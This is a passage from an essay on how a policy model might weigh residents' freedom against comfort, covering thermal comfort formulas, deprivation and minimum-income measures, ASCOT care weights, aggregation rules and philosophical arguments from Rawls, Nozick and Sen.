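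Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to attribute such a view to him, but Axios stood by its report. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes his reply at length. He says that people have always defended autocracy by claiming that it makes better decisions. He doubts the claim, but thinks that legitimacy and self-determination should come first even if it is true, and that the same argument applies "word for word" to government by AI. All three executives treat self-government as something that good results cannot replace, so an index of results cannot measure it.

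The line between delegating tasks to AI and being governed by it is not always clear. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei distinguishes AI that governs society from AI that completes a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. The car is easy to classify because the passenger chooses the destination and can go back to driving. Allocating a city's housing is harder to classify. Officials could hand over the whole task, but whoever does it also decides how to weigh a family's needs against a pensioner's. If a city council delegated many such tasks, it could have little left to decide, even if it had good reasons for delegating each one.

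Whether the council still governs depends more on whether it can take tasks back than on how many it has handed over. A legal right to take them back may not be enough. If the council had dismissed its housing staff ten years earlier and nobody could predict what would happen without the machine, it might keep renewing the contract whatever the voters wanted. Castro also quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose biggest fear is that people will no longer understand finance, politics or science.

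## Comfort of body, home and circumstances

The benevolent planner's subjects may be very comfortable even though they cannot govern themselves. Comfort is harder to measure than temperature and income data might suggest, because it has three parts that need separate indicators. Bodily ease is the absence of pain, cold, excessive heat and other physical irritation at a particular moment. Adequate material conditions are the goods, services and income that a person needs for an acceptable standard of living. Relief from worry means not having to fear losing either.

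### Comfort, pleasure and luxury

The economist Tibor Scitovsky distinguished comfort from pleasure in *The Joyless Economy* (1976). People and animals look for stimulation when they are bored, which suggests that the best level of arousal is above zero. Psychologists had once assumed that people and animals act only to remove disturbances such as hunger. Reason's review of the book, *The Joyless Economy* (1977), explains that comfort means being at the best level of arousal, while pleasure accompanies changes in the level. The Social Science Library's summary of Scitovsky's chapter on the subject compares comfort to speed and pleasure to acceleration or braking. For example, coming out of the snow into a heated room gives a few minutes of pleasure and comfort that can last all evening.

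Scitovsky also thought that people choose comfort too often. Becchetti and Lubicz, in *Scitovsky Was Right…and There Is More*, describe comfort goods as things that relieve pain or stress but can create dependence. Stimulus goods satisfy curiosity and a taste for variety and complexity, and their effect on well-being fades less. The architect Michael Benedikt objected that two categories are too few and, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *What Do Consumers Really Want?*, proposed six, from the need for survival to the need for freedom. Two categories probably can't classify everything people buy, since dinner with friends both relieves hunger and stimulates.

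The contrast is still useful for measurement. If comfort has a best level, more of what produces it is not always better. For example, a room at 30 °C is less comfortable than one at 22 °C. The timing of a survey also matters, because people who moved from the street into a warm room last week may report the pleasure of the change, while their answers a year later will better reflect how comfortable the room is.

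Happiness is broader than comfort or pleasure, so a climber can be happy on a freezing mountain and a widower can be miserable in a comfortable home. Luxury is whatever goes beyond an adequate standard of living, so defining it requires first deciding what is adequate.

### Predicting how warm people feel

The most developed measure of comfort concerns warmth. The Danish engineer P. Ole Fanger devised the predicted mean vote, which estimates how warm a group of people would say they felt, on average. The scale has seven points: cold (−3), cool (−2), slightly cool (−1), neutral (0), slightly warm (1), warm (2) and hot (3).

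The calculation has six inputs. Four describe the room: air temperature, the temperature of the surrounding surfaces, air speed and humidity. The other two are the heat that people's activity produces and the insulation of their clothes. Biswas, Ishii and colleagues (2025), in *Association of thermal perceptions, metabolic rate, clothing, and local skin temperature*, give the full formula, which has the form

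PMV = (0.303 × exp(−0.036M) + 0.028) × L,

where M is the heat a person produces, in watts per square metre of body surface. L is this heat, minus any energy that goes into mechanical work and minus the heat that a comfortable person would lose in that room through skin, breath, radiation and air movement. If L is zero, the gains and losses balance and the predicted vote is neutral.

Someone doing desk work produces about 70 watts per square metre, which makes the first factor about 0.052. If the room would draw off 19 watts per square metre more than that person produces, L is −19 and the predicted vote is about −1, or slightly cool.

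A second formula converts the vote into the predicted percentage dissatisfied, meaning the share of people who would vote at least two steps from neutral:

PPD = 100 − 95 × exp(−0.03353 × PMV⁴ − 0.2179 × PMV²).

For a vote of −1, the exponent is −0.251 and the exponential is 0.778, so the formula predicts that 100 − 95 × 0.778, or about 26% of people, will be dissatisfied. A vote of −2 gives 77%. A neutral vote still gives 5%, because no temperature suits everybody. American guidance treats votes between −0.5 and 0.5 as comfortable, and the formula predicts that about 10% will be dissatisfied at either end of that range.

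The current international standard, ISO's *Ergonomics of the thermal environment* (2025), still uses both formulas. It has separate tests for draughts, cold floors and uneven radiant heat, since a person whose body is in thermal balance overall can still have cold feet. It applies to "healthy men and women", which leaves out many of the people a housing office deals with.

### Tests in real buildings

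Fanger based his formula on climate-chamber experiments with 1,396 people, most of them of college age. *Analysis of the accuracy on PMV* (Cheung, Schiavon and colleagues, 2019) compared the formula with 56,771 votes from field studies in ordinary buildings around the world. The formula predicted the correct point on the scale 34% of the time, and its average error was one point. About 41% of the votes were neutral, so predicting "neutral" every time would have been correct more often.

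Fanger's formula is meant to predict the average vote of a group rather than each person's vote. Even for group averages, however, Cheung and colleagues found that when the predicted vote rose by one point, the actual vote rose by only 0.41. In rooms where the formula predicted that people would feel cold, they said on average that they felt slightly cool.

The formula also predicted dissatisfaction poorly. Where it predicted a neutral vote, about a quarter of people called the conditions unacceptable, five times the expected share. The share was about the same where it predicted that people would feel cool or cold. Some of this error may come from the data, because field researchers often have to guess how much insulation people's clothes provide. But a housing office would have to guess too, and on this evidence the formula would hardly help it tell acceptable rooms from unacceptable ones.

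When Cheung and colleagues put people's actual votes into the second formula, it predicted dissatisfaction fairly well for those who felt close to neutral but still exaggerated it for those who felt cold or hot. The main problem is therefore predicting how warm people will feel. The American standard dropped the percentage dissatisfied in 2017 because it matched field studies poorly.

Machine learning can better predict a person's thermal comfort by learning from that person's own answers, but it needs 60 to 200 of them. Some researchers hoped to avoid this by grouping people with similar traits, such as personality or satisfaction with life, and predicting a newcomer's preferences from the group's. *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (Hirsch, Ceplak and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on 20 people from the original research and on 72 office workers who answered questions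 on their watches for four weeks. By the original study's measure of accuracy, the models did no better than always predicting the most common answer. By a measure that gives rare answers equal weight, they did worse than random guesses weighted by how common each answer was. For now, a city would do better to ask residents whether they are too cold than to predict it with these models.

### Metabolism and sex

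The value used for body heat has caused a dispute about whether the standards make offices too cold for women. In *Energy consumption in buildings and female thermal demand* (2015), Boris Kingma and Wouter van Marken Lichtenbelt argued that the usual values are based on an average man and may overestimate women's heat production by up to 35%. Someone who produces less heat needs a warmer room. The researchers measured 16 young women doing light office work, who produced an average of 48 watts per square metre, compared with a standard resting value of 58.

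The building scientist Gail Brager accepted the measurements but doubted that they explain why women are cold at work. Science News' *Building standards aren’t to blame for chilly offices* reports her reply that the standards reflect the votes of men and women who wore the same clothes and did the same tasks in experiments. Preferences in those experiments varied far more between individuals than between the sexes. If the formula was fitted partly to women's votes, its predictions need not be biased against women, even if its standard value for heat production is wrong for them.

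Thermostat settings support Brager's claim. A 2009 study of 100 office buildings found an average temperature of 22.9 °C in summer, which was below the recommended range, and 23.4 °C in winter, although no standard required offices to be colder in summer than in winter.

Individual differences remain large even in a well-run building. Biswas and colleagues surveyed 89 workers in a Tokyo office in summer, with the air at about 25 °C. They classified 29 as having a "cold constitution", based on symptoms such as cold hands in summer. These workers felt colder than their colleagues and wanted more warmth, but did not report significantly less comfort or more dissatisfaction. This is a problem for any measure that infers discomfort from feeling cold. In winter, when both groups wore more clothes, they no longer differed significantly in how warm they felt.

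### The adaptive model

People who feel too warm can open a window or take off a sweater, and they expect different temperatures in different seasons. The adaptive model of thermal comfort therefore predicts the most comfortable indoor temperature from the weather. The version in the American standard covers buildings without mechanical cooling whose occupants can open windows and choose their clothes. It is

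comfortable temperature = 17.8 + 0.31 × T,

where T is the recent average outdoor temperature in degrees Celsius. When T is 15, the most comfortable indoor temperature is about 22.5 °C, and when T is 25, it is about 25.6 °C.

Some field results fit the idea that control changes what feels comfortable. Fanger's formula was least accurate in homes, at 25%, and Cheung and colleagues suggest this is because people have more ways to adjust there. The formula tracked average votes best in classrooms, where pupils may have little control because the teacher decides whether to open the windows, much as the experimenter set the conditions in Fanger's chambers.

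Other results are harder to interpret. The formula tracked average votes better in air-conditioned buildings than in naturally ventilated ones. Supporters of the adaptive model see this as a sign that people with openable windows adapt, but Humphreys and Nicol think the formula only looks better with air conditioning because temperatures vary less there. Its accuracy for individual votes was almost the same in both kinds of building (35% and 34%). Fanger later accepted a correction for people without air conditioning in warm climates, which shrinks the predicted vote towards neutral. The figure of 0.41 suggests a similar correction for buildings in general, but mistakes in recording clothing and activity would also produce a figure well below 1, so it does not prove that people adapted.

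If control does affect comfort, temperature readings from the city's assigned building could be a misleading measure of comfort. A bedroom at 25 °C may suit a resident who can open the window and feel stifling to one who can't. An index that includes both comfort and the number of household matters a resident decides may then count control over the window twice. The latest edition of the international standard no longer includes its text on adaptation and diversity, and ISO now refers readers to other documents for disabled people and for national differences. A policy model that used only the standard's formula would not account for either.

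### Lists of things people cannot afford

For material comfort, the European Union counts what people have to go without. Eurostat, its statistical office, defines severe material and social deprivation as an "enforced lack" of necessary and desirable items. The list has 13, and people count as severely deprived if they cannot afford at least seven. Seven items concern the household:

- keeping the home adequately warm
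- paying rent, mortgage and bills on time
- meeting an unexpected expense
- a week's holiday away from home each year
- a meal with meat, fish or a vegetarian equivalent every second day
- a car
- replacing worn-out furniture

The other six concern the individual: new clothes, two pairs of shoes, a little spending money each week, regular leisure activities, a monthly meal or drink with friends or family, and an internet connection.

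Because the measure counts only enforced lacks, it does not class a cyclist who doesn't want a car as deprived. It therefore includes a little of what the capability approach requires, since it takes into account what people could have as well as what they do have.

In 2024, 27.5 million people in the EU experienced severe material deprivation (Giannetti, 2025, *27.5 million people in the EU experience severe material deprivation*). The rate was 6.3% of the population in 2025 (The Brussels Times, *Youth deprivation stagnant across EU as overall poverty risks worsen in 2025*). An estimated 41.3 million people, or 9.2%, could not keep their home adequately warm in 2024 (European Commission, *Inability to keep home adequately warm*). At least 13.8 million of them therefore did not count as severely deprived.

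Many severely deprived people can keep their homes warm. In Belgium, 75.6% of them can heat their homes comfortably in winter, according to Statbel's *Household Energy Efficiency*. A government that used severe deprivation to find cold homes would miss many of them and send heating engineers to many warm ones.

Answers about warmth also depend on what people are used to. The Commission notes that a German with central heating might feel too cold at a temperature that a Portuguese person finds acceptable. But habit does not explain which countries have the highest rates. Business Forum's *Romania exceeds EU average for energy poverty in 2024* (2026) lists these as 19.0% in Bulgaria and Greece, 18.0% in Lithuania and 17.5% in Spain. If habit explained the pattern, Greece and Spain should have low rates, because people there are used to mild winters and cooler homes. Low incomes and poor insulation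 are more likely explanations.

A single survey question can replace the whole list. The European Social Survey asks whether people are living comfortably on their present income, coping, finding it difficult or finding it very difficult. This allows for needs that a list leaves out, such as those of a couple with a good salary and a severely disabled child, who may own every item and still be struggling. But the answer also depends on people's expectations, so those who have adapted to having very little may say they live comfortably on it. Worry may affect the answer too, since someone who expects to lose their job next month might hesitate to say "comfortably" even if their present income is ample.

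### Budgets set by the public

Members of the public define what counts as "adequate" for Britain's Minimum Income Standard. Researchers at Loughborough University ask groups of pensioners, parents and working-age adults without children to discuss in detail what a household like theirs needs to live with dignity and take part in society. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *A Minimum Income Standard for the United Kingdom in 2026* (2026) describes the latest round, in which 13 groups of seven to nine people reviewed lists that earlier groups had drawn up in 2024. They could change an item only if they gave a clear reason and reached consensus. Experts advise on food and fuel, and the researchers then price everything on the list.

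The groups have to decide item by item what is adequate and what is a luxury. When a man in Bristol suggested that hair braiding was a luxury, a woman answered that her children, who have mixed heritage, needed it. The groups kept enough money in the budget for braiding natural hair. They also included a holiday in the UK and a streaming service with adverts, but no car for city households without children. The budget covers enough fuel to heat the home properly and doesn't assume that people will save money by sitting in the cold.

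| Household | Yearly earnings needed in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Single working-age adult | £31,500 |
| Lone parent with two children | £67,600 |
| Couple with two children | £77,400 between them |

A lone parent with two children who works full-time on the legal minimum wage reaches 67% of the standard, and a couple who both work full-time on that wage reach 80%. Nation.Cymru's *4m UK households in work not earning enough for decent life* (2026) reports that 4.2 million working households were below the standard in the year before Labour took office. Padley and Ellis (2026) report that 2.8 million pensioners, or 23%, were below it in 2023/24.

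Comparing these figures with later ones will need care because the standard has changed. In 2026 the groups decided that families and pensioners could no longer realistically expect social housing, so every budget now assumes private renting. A single pensioner needs about £5,000 a year more in private housing than in social housing, and a lone parent with two children has to earn about £7,800 more. The change reflects a loss of options for people looking for a home, but more pensioners live in social housing than rent privately. A pensioner who has had a council flat for 20 years could have everything on the list with an income thousands of pounds below the new standard.

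The process depends on the judgement of about a hundred people, and other groups might have decided differently. But participants have to defend each item to people who may disagree, which a survey doesn't require. The standard can also follow the way people live better than a list by experts can. Since 2014, for example, the groups have treated home internet access as essential for every household.

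Unlike budgets set by national groups, decent living standards apply one list to the whole world, which makes countries comparable and lets researchers work out what meeting the standards would take. In *Subnational survey data reveal persistent gaps in living standards*, Hoffmann, Patange and colleagues define them as universal material preconditions for well-being, and track ten of them through household surveys in 75 low- and middle-income countries from 1990 to 2021. REMASS's *New study estimates that moderate additions to societies material stocks could achieve* reports that billions of people still fall short, but that the world could close the gaps with 12% more buildings, infrastructure and machinery. At current rates of construction, this could happen by 2030 if countries gave it priority.

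A universal list cannot include everything that people need to take part in a particular society. A British pensioner could meet a global standard and still be unable to afford a birthday present for a grandchild, which the British groups include in the minimum. The global standards are therefore better for finding severe shortages, while the British standard is better for judging whether people live acceptably by the standards of those around them.

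### Three tenants

Suppose three tenants of the invented city live in similar flats. One prefers the cold and keeps her flat at 15 °C, although she could easily pay for more heat. Another's flat is also at 15 °C, but because he cannot afford the heating. A third has a warm flat and a good income, but her landlord has started talking about selling it. They might score as follows.

| Measure | Prefers the cold | Cannot afford heat | Fears eviction |
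|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted mean vote | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Predicted percentage dissatisfied | 77% | 77% | 5% |
| Wants to be warmer | No | Yes | No |
| Can afford to keep the home warm | Yes | No | Yes |
| Living comfortably on present income | Yes | No | Yes |
| Often lies awake worrying about losing the home | No | No | Yes |

The predicted vote cannot distinguish the woman who likes the cold from the man who can't pay for heating, because its six inputs don't include what people want or can afford. The European question can tell them apart if both answer honestly. BHAS, the statistics agency of Bosnia and Herzegovina, defines the indicator as the share of people "unable to afford" adequate warmth, so a preference for the cold does not count.

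But the answers are self-reported, and the European Commission warns that poor households may deny their situation. It gives the example of an elderly person with no working heating who keeps warm with blankets. If the man in the cold flat says he manages well, the city cannot tell him from the woman who prefers the cold. The city could ask both whether they would turn up the heating if it were free. She would say no, and he would probably say yes unless he had grown so used to the cold that he no longer wanted anything else.

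This matters more once a model optimises the indicator. The city's index counts nights when the bedroom stays warm, so a model that maximised it would gain as much from heating the flat of the woman who likes the cold as that of the man who is freezing. Counting nights when residents are as warm as they want to be would avoid this, but the city would have to ask them instead of just measuring the temperature.

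A tenant can pass every test of warmth and income and still fear eviction. In the British groups, a pensioner in Bristol wanted to be sure that nobody would suddenly send a letter telling him to leave, and parents in Cardiff worried about children having to change schools. The Minimum Income Standard turns their requirements into a sum of money, but a budget for rent doesn't give a tenant the right to stay in a flat that the owner wants to sell. Kimhur's Dutch indicator of housing security would also miss this tenant, because she could cope with a rent increase or a short illness.

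To find such tenants, the city would need to measure both their risk of eviction and how much they worry about it. It could record how much notice landlords must give and on what grounds they can evict, and ask tenants how often they lose sleep over their housing. The answers will sometimes not match the records. Someone who has been evicted before may stay anxious even with a lifetime lease, and a tenant whose landlord plans to sell may feel secure because they haven't been told. If the city measured only worry, it could improve its figures by helping landlords hide planned sales.

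## Weighing freedom against comfort

The city can count the dwellings open to a resident and the nights when the bedroom is warm, but it still has to decide how many warm nights are worth one more dwelling. English social care already has a questionnaire for this kind of trade-off, the Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit (ASCOT), designed for people who get help with tasks such as washing, dressing and shopping. It puts control over daily life and two kinds of comfort on a single scale, using weights based on choices made by the public.

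### How ASCOT weighs control against comfort

*Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit SCT4 (ASCOT-SCT4) Guidance* (Towers, Towers and colleagues, 2026) describes eight domains: control over daily life, personal cleanliness and comfort, food and drink, safety, social contact, occupation, cleanliness and comfort of the home, and dignity. For each domain, respondents choose one of four statements. For control, these are having as much as they want, an adequate amount, some but not enough, or none. Netten, Burge and colleagues (2012), in *Outcomes of social care for adults*, added the top level, which draws partly on the capability approach, to separate people who can live as they wish from people whose needs are merely met.

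To set the weights, Netten and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 members of the public. Each person considered eight imaginary situations, each combining one statement from every domain. For example, someone might have a home as comfortable as they want, and some control over daily life but not enough. People picked the best statement in each situation, then the worst, then the next best and the next worst. A statistical model converted these choices into a value for each statement, on a scale where having no control is 0 and having as much control as one wants is 1. These were also the lowest and highest values of all 32 statements.

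The table shows how much value a person loses at each step down.

| Step down | Control | Personal comfort | Comfort of the home |
|---|---|---|---|
| From ideal to adequate | 0.081 | 0.122 | 0.083 |
| From adequate to less than adequate | 0.378 | 0.524 | 0.406 |
| From less than adequate to the lowest level | 0.541 | 0.070 | 0.086 |
| Whole range | 1.000 | 0.716 | 0.575 |

Losing all control is worse than falling to the bottom level of either kind of comfort, but not as bad as falling to the bottom of both (1.291). More than half of the value of control comes from having some rather than none. Dropping from adequate to less than adequate is a bigger loss for either kind of comfort than for control. Netten and colleagues say their results support the government's emphasis on giving people who use care more control. The weights support this most strongly for people who have no control.

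A person's final score is 0.203 × (sum of the eight values) − 0.466. A score of 1 is the ideal state, and 0 is as bad as being dead. A smaller group set this scale by comparing ten years in an imperfect state with fewer years in the ideal one. If ten years in a state seem worth seven ideal years, that state scores 0.7.

Suppose a resident of the invented city needs daily care and is at the second level in the five domains other than control and comfort. Those five domains together contribute 3.539. In the assigned room, both kinds of comfort are ideal but the resident has less control than they need. The sum is 3.539 + 0.541 + 0.911 + 0.863 = 5.854, for a score of 0.72. In a flat paid for with the grant, the resident has all the control they want and is adequately clean, but the flat is not comfortable enough. The sum is 3.539 + 1.000 + 0.789 + 0.374 = 5.702, for a score of 0.69. The room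 scores slightly higher, but if the staff made every decision, its score would fall to 0.61, below the flat's.

The gap of 0.03 is too small to decide much for one person. When Netten and colleagues interviewed people a second time, the reliability of the score was 0.68, below their target of at least 0.8. The interviews were 74 days apart on average, so some people's lives may have changed in between.

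Netten and colleagues interviewed 458 people who had received equipment such as aids for the home, and found no substantive difference between how they and the public weighed control. But only 28% of those using services had as much control as they wanted, compared with 62% of the public. Among those using services, 69% had a home as clean and comfortable as they wanted. *What’s important when caring for a loved one*, an Austrian survey about a version of ASCOT for unpaid carers, also found control among the most valued domains.

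Because ASCOT adds up the values, enough comfort can make up for a complete lack of control. Someone with no control over daily life scores 0.79 if they can do enough of the things they value and are at the ideal level in the other six domains. That is higher than the 0.76 scored by someone with an adequate level of everything, including control. The researchers tested the sum against people's judgements of 64 whole states, and a straight line fitted well. But this was a test of the total across all eight domains, so it gives little reason to believe that comfort can compensate for having no control.

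### Average, geometric mean and floor

An average is only one way to combine two scores. Suppose policy A scores 0.7 on freedom and 0.6 on comfort, and policy B scores 0.4 and 0.95. B has the higher equal-weight average, but A has the higher geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. A would also be chosen if policies had to score a minimum of 0.5 on freedom, because B would be rejected.

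| Rule | Policy A | Policy B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.650 | 0.675 | B |
| Average, with comfort scores halved | 0.500 | 0.438 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.648 | 0.616 | A |
| Geometric mean, with comfort scores halved | 0.458 | 0.436 | A |
| Average, with a freedom floor of 0.5 | 0.650 | excluded | A |

A leads B by 0.3 on freedom and trails by 0.35 on comfort. If w is the weight on freedom and 1 − w is the weight on comfort, A has the higher weighted average when 0.3w is greater than 0.35(1 − w), which means w must be above about 0.54. A city that gave freedom a weight of 0.55 would choose A, and one that gave it 0.5 would choose B, though few people could say why one weight was right and the other wrong.

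Changing the comfort scale can reverse a ranking by average, as extending the range for dwellings did for the grant and the room. If the analysts double the scale's length by raising its top, comfort scores halve and A has the higher average. The geometric mean ranks A first on both scales, because A has 1.75 times B's freedom and B has 1.58 times A's comfort, and halving both comfort scores doesn't change these ratios.

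The geometric mean is sensitive to the bottom of the scale instead. If the analysts extended the freedom scale downwards until it was twice as long, A's freedom score would rise to 0.85 and B's to 0.70. The geometric means would then be 0.71 for A and 0.82 for B, so B would rank above A. To use this rule well, the city needs a meaningful zero, such as having no dwelling to choose from. A policy with no freedom at all scores zero however comfortable it is. Since the product of the two scores rises fastest when the lower one improves, a model that maximises it will concentrate on whichever goal has the lower score.

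Officials can state a floor in ordinary terms. "Every resident must have at least three dwellings to choose from" means the same thing whatever scales the analysts use. Such a floor also protects individuals, which a floor on the average score would not, since an average of 0.7 could include residents at 0.1. The drawback is that a policy fails if it leaves one resident with two dwellings, even if it makes everyone else far more comfortable. A floor also doesn't rank the policies that meet it, so the city needs another rule to choose among them.

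### Whether freedom and comfort share a scale

The average and the geometric mean both produce a single number, so using either means assuming that freedom and comfort can be exchanged at a definite rate. An example from the philosopher Joseph Raz casts doubt on this. Someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be.

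The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out the general argument:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good either, since any improvement to A would then have put it ahead.

No index can represent this, because any index must give A and B either different scores, which contradicts the first premise, or the same score, which contradicts the third.

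Options can be compared even when their values have no common unit. Chang's *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* calls two things incommensurable if no unit measures the value of both, and incomparable if neither is better and they are not equal or related in any other positive way. Justice and mercy have no common unit, but a just policy of proportionate punishment still does more for a state's legitimacy than a traffic warden's merciful decision to let someone off a parking ticket. Chang argues that incommensurability makes cost-benefit analysis a crude rule of thumb at best, but that governments can still compare policies.

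Chang thinks options like the two careers are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. The philosopher John Broome thinks "better" is vague, like "bald", and has borderline cases. Others suspect that one career is better and that people don't know enough to tell which. The dispute matters for the theory of value, but a city can respond in much the same way whichever view is right.

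The city could use a range of weights and call one policy better only if it has the higher weighted average at every weight in the range. Suppose the weight on freedom runs from 0.4 to 0.6. A and B are then unranked, because B scores higher below 0.54 and A scores higher above it. Raising A's freedom score slightly, to 0.72, makes it better than the original A at every weight, but it is still unranked against B, which scores higher at weights below 0.52. This is the pattern in Raz's example. The method can still settle easy cases. A policy with a freedom score of 0.1 and a comfort score of 0.95 scores lower than A at every weight in the range.

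This method will sometimes produce no winner, and a city that uses it will then have to decide another way, such as by a vote. I think that is better than letting the result depend on the second decimal place of a weight, but it gives up the main convenience of an index.

### The priority of liberty

Some people object to any exchange rate because they think freedom should come first. John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) gives this priority to a list of basic liberties, including the right to vote, freedom of speech and assembly, and liberty of conscience. A just society may limit them only to protect liberty, even if limiting them for other reasons would make people richer. Rawls asks what principles people would choose if they did not know their own religion, talents or aims, and argues that they would not risk the freedom to pursue their deepest commitments for a higher income.

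This priority does not apply to a freedom score like the city's, because Rawls's list protects particular liberties, not the number of options. If the score always came first, a policy with 0.71 for freedom and nothing for comfort would beat policy A, which has 0.70 and 0.6. It would be absurd to leave people cold and hungry so that they could choose from one more studio. Rawls's priority also holds only once a society has the resources to let people exercise those liberties effectively. In a policy model, it would work best as a set of floors. The model would first reject any policy that, for example, stopped tenants from organising, and then compare the rest.

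The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in 1973 that people might reasonably give up some political rights, at least for a time, in return for much better living conditions. In the ASCOT results, the public's weights let comfort outweigh control, but this doesn't directly support Hart's objection because control over daily life is not one of Rawls's basic liberties. The averages also can't show how many people would refuse to trade control away, because Netten and colleagues asked for second choices partly to reduce the influence of people who put one domain first regardless of the others.

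A familiar reply to both Raz and Rawls is that governments trade these goods whenever they pass a budget. Money spent on heating cannot also pay for legal advice that would help tenants stay where they want to live. Even elections and courts cost money, and no country spends everything it has on them. If the city refuses to write down a weight, it will still make the trade, but nobody will be able to see or challenge how it weighed the two goods.

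The reply is right that the trade-off is unavoidable, but it doesn't establish a common scale. If the city chooses B over A, an analyst who assumes a weighted average can infer only that the city's weight on freedom was below 0.54. Next year the city might make a choice that implies a weight above 0.6, because a different party won or a newspaper ran a story about cold flats. Past budgets may contain no consistent rate. They also include trades that a government should not have made, such as saving money by leaving people in prison for months before trial.

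### Huxley's Savage and Nozick's machine

Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) depicts a society where comfort is nearly perfect. The World State breeds and conditions people to like their assigned jobs, and gives them a drug called soma whenever they feel low. John, known as the Savage, grew up outside it. When one of its rulers explains that the system keeps everyone comfortable, John answers that he doesn't want comfort. He wants God, poetry, danger and freedom, and accepts that he is "claiming the right to be unhappy".

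Many readers side with the Savage, which suggests that no amount of comfort makes up for losing everything else. But the World State has also abolished families, serious art, religion and most science, so readers may be objecting to those losses rather than to the loss of choice. The story compares two extremes, so it gives no guidance about policies A and B, which both offer some of each good. Huxley later regretted giving the Savage only two options, life in the World State or life in a primitive village. The Savage also claims a right to hardship for himself, and his preference doesn't justify imposing hardship on other people, such as a pensioner who wants a heated home.

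Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) describes a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. They would believe they were writing a great novel or making friends. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in, because they want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them.

Someone inside the machine, or a contented citizen of the World State, could honestly choose the top statement for all eight ASCOT domains, including control over daily life, and get a perfect score of 1.00. Besides surveying residents, the city would therefore need to check some facts, such as whether a resident who asked to leave could do so.

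But Nozick's machine doesn't show that freedom is what people would miss. Its users enter voluntarily, choose their own experiences and come out every two years to choose again. People who refuse may care mainly about contact with reality, and some may just dislike change. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine. When the question gave no details of their real lives, about half said they would stay. If people cared only about reality, far more should have wanted to leave.

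### Sen's liberal paradox

Instead of scoring freedom and comfort separately, a planner could ask everyone to rank the possible outcomes and then combine the rankings. People who value freedom would put the freer outcomes higher, so it might seem that freedom could look after itself. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that this fails even for a very modest kind of freedom. No method of combining rankings can always meet three conditions and still produce a consistent result:

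- Unrestricted domain: the method works whatever people prefer.
- The Pareto principle: if everyone prefers x to y, the method ranks x above y.
- Minimal liberalism: at least two people each have some private matter, such as whether to sleep on their back or their side, on which their own preference decides how the method ranks two outcomes.

Sen's example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once banned for obscenity, and two people called Prude and Lewd. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it or nobody does. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to have to read it, and would rather read it than see it go unread. Their rankings are:

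| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |

Minimal liberalism lets Prude decide whether to read the book, so "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads". It lets Lewd make the same decision, so "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads". But both prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so the Pareto principle ranks "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads". The ranking is therefore circular, and whichever outcome the planner chooses, one of the conditions ranks another outcome above it.

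The proof also works when the two private matters have no outcome in common. Suppose the first person decides between x and y, and the second between z and w. If the first ranks the outcomes w, x, y, z and the second ranks them y, z, w, x, both prefer w to x and y to z. Liberalism requires x to rank above y and z above w, which again creates a cycle. If both people controlled the same pair, Liberalism would require contradictory rankings whenever they disagreed.

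The economists Hillinger and Lapham replied in 1971 that liberalism was never meant to protect choices that affect others, and Lewd's reading clearly upsets Prude. Sen (1971), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, answered that such a liberalism is an "empty box", because it would defend a person's freedom only as long as nobody objected. People need a right to read a book or wear a dress mainly when others would like to stop them. Sen's answer seems decisive against a liberalism that yields to any objection, though a narrower version could still exclude choices that do real harm.

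Other critics, including Nozick and the philosopher Allan Gibbard, reply that people can trade their rights. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promises not to, and both would be happier. The agreement is voluntary, so it violates nobody's freedom. But it may be hard to keep. Once Prude has the book, he would rather leave it unread, and Lewd would have to watch him to make sure he was reading it. A society that enforced such contracts would have to police the private matters it had set out to protect.

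Nozick also denies that rights belong in a ranking. On this view, Prude's right settles whether Prude reads, Lewd's right settles whether Lewd reads, and society ranks only what is left. The circle disappears because nobody claims that one outcome is socially better than another. But Lewd then reads the book, although both would have preferred that Prude read it. Anyone who accepts this reply has to accept that respecting rights can leave everyone less satisfied.

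Switching to another idea of freedom may not avoid Sen's paradox. List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican*, argues that Pettit's freedom from domination is so similar in form to Sen's minimal liberalism that it leads to a version of the same paradox.

Sen suggested giving up the Pareto principle in some cases, or hoping that people would come to respect one another's private choices. The economist Julian Blau showed that the paradox arises only when people have "nosy" preferences about those choices. Most economists would be reluctant to give up the Pareto principle, because that means ignoring something everyone wants. The law professors Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell use a related result to argue that people who care about welfare should give up independent principles of fairness instead. But Prude and Lewd agree only because one wants to prevent a pleasure and the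 other wants to cause a discomfort, which seems a poor reason to overrule their private choices.

The problem could easily arise in a policy model that maximises reported satisfaction. Gibbard described two neighbours who hate each other. Alice wants a blue house and Bob a green one, but each would live in a house of a colour they hate, red for Alice and yellow for Bob, if the other had to do the same. A model that counted these feelings would require Alice to paint her house red and Bob to paint his yellow, and both would report more satisfaction than before. The designers could prevent this by leaving house colours out of the set of policies. Noise would be harder to leave out, because a neighbour who complains about a party may want to sleep or may just dislike the guests, and the satisfaction score would be the same in either case.

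## Freedom as the number of goals a person can reach

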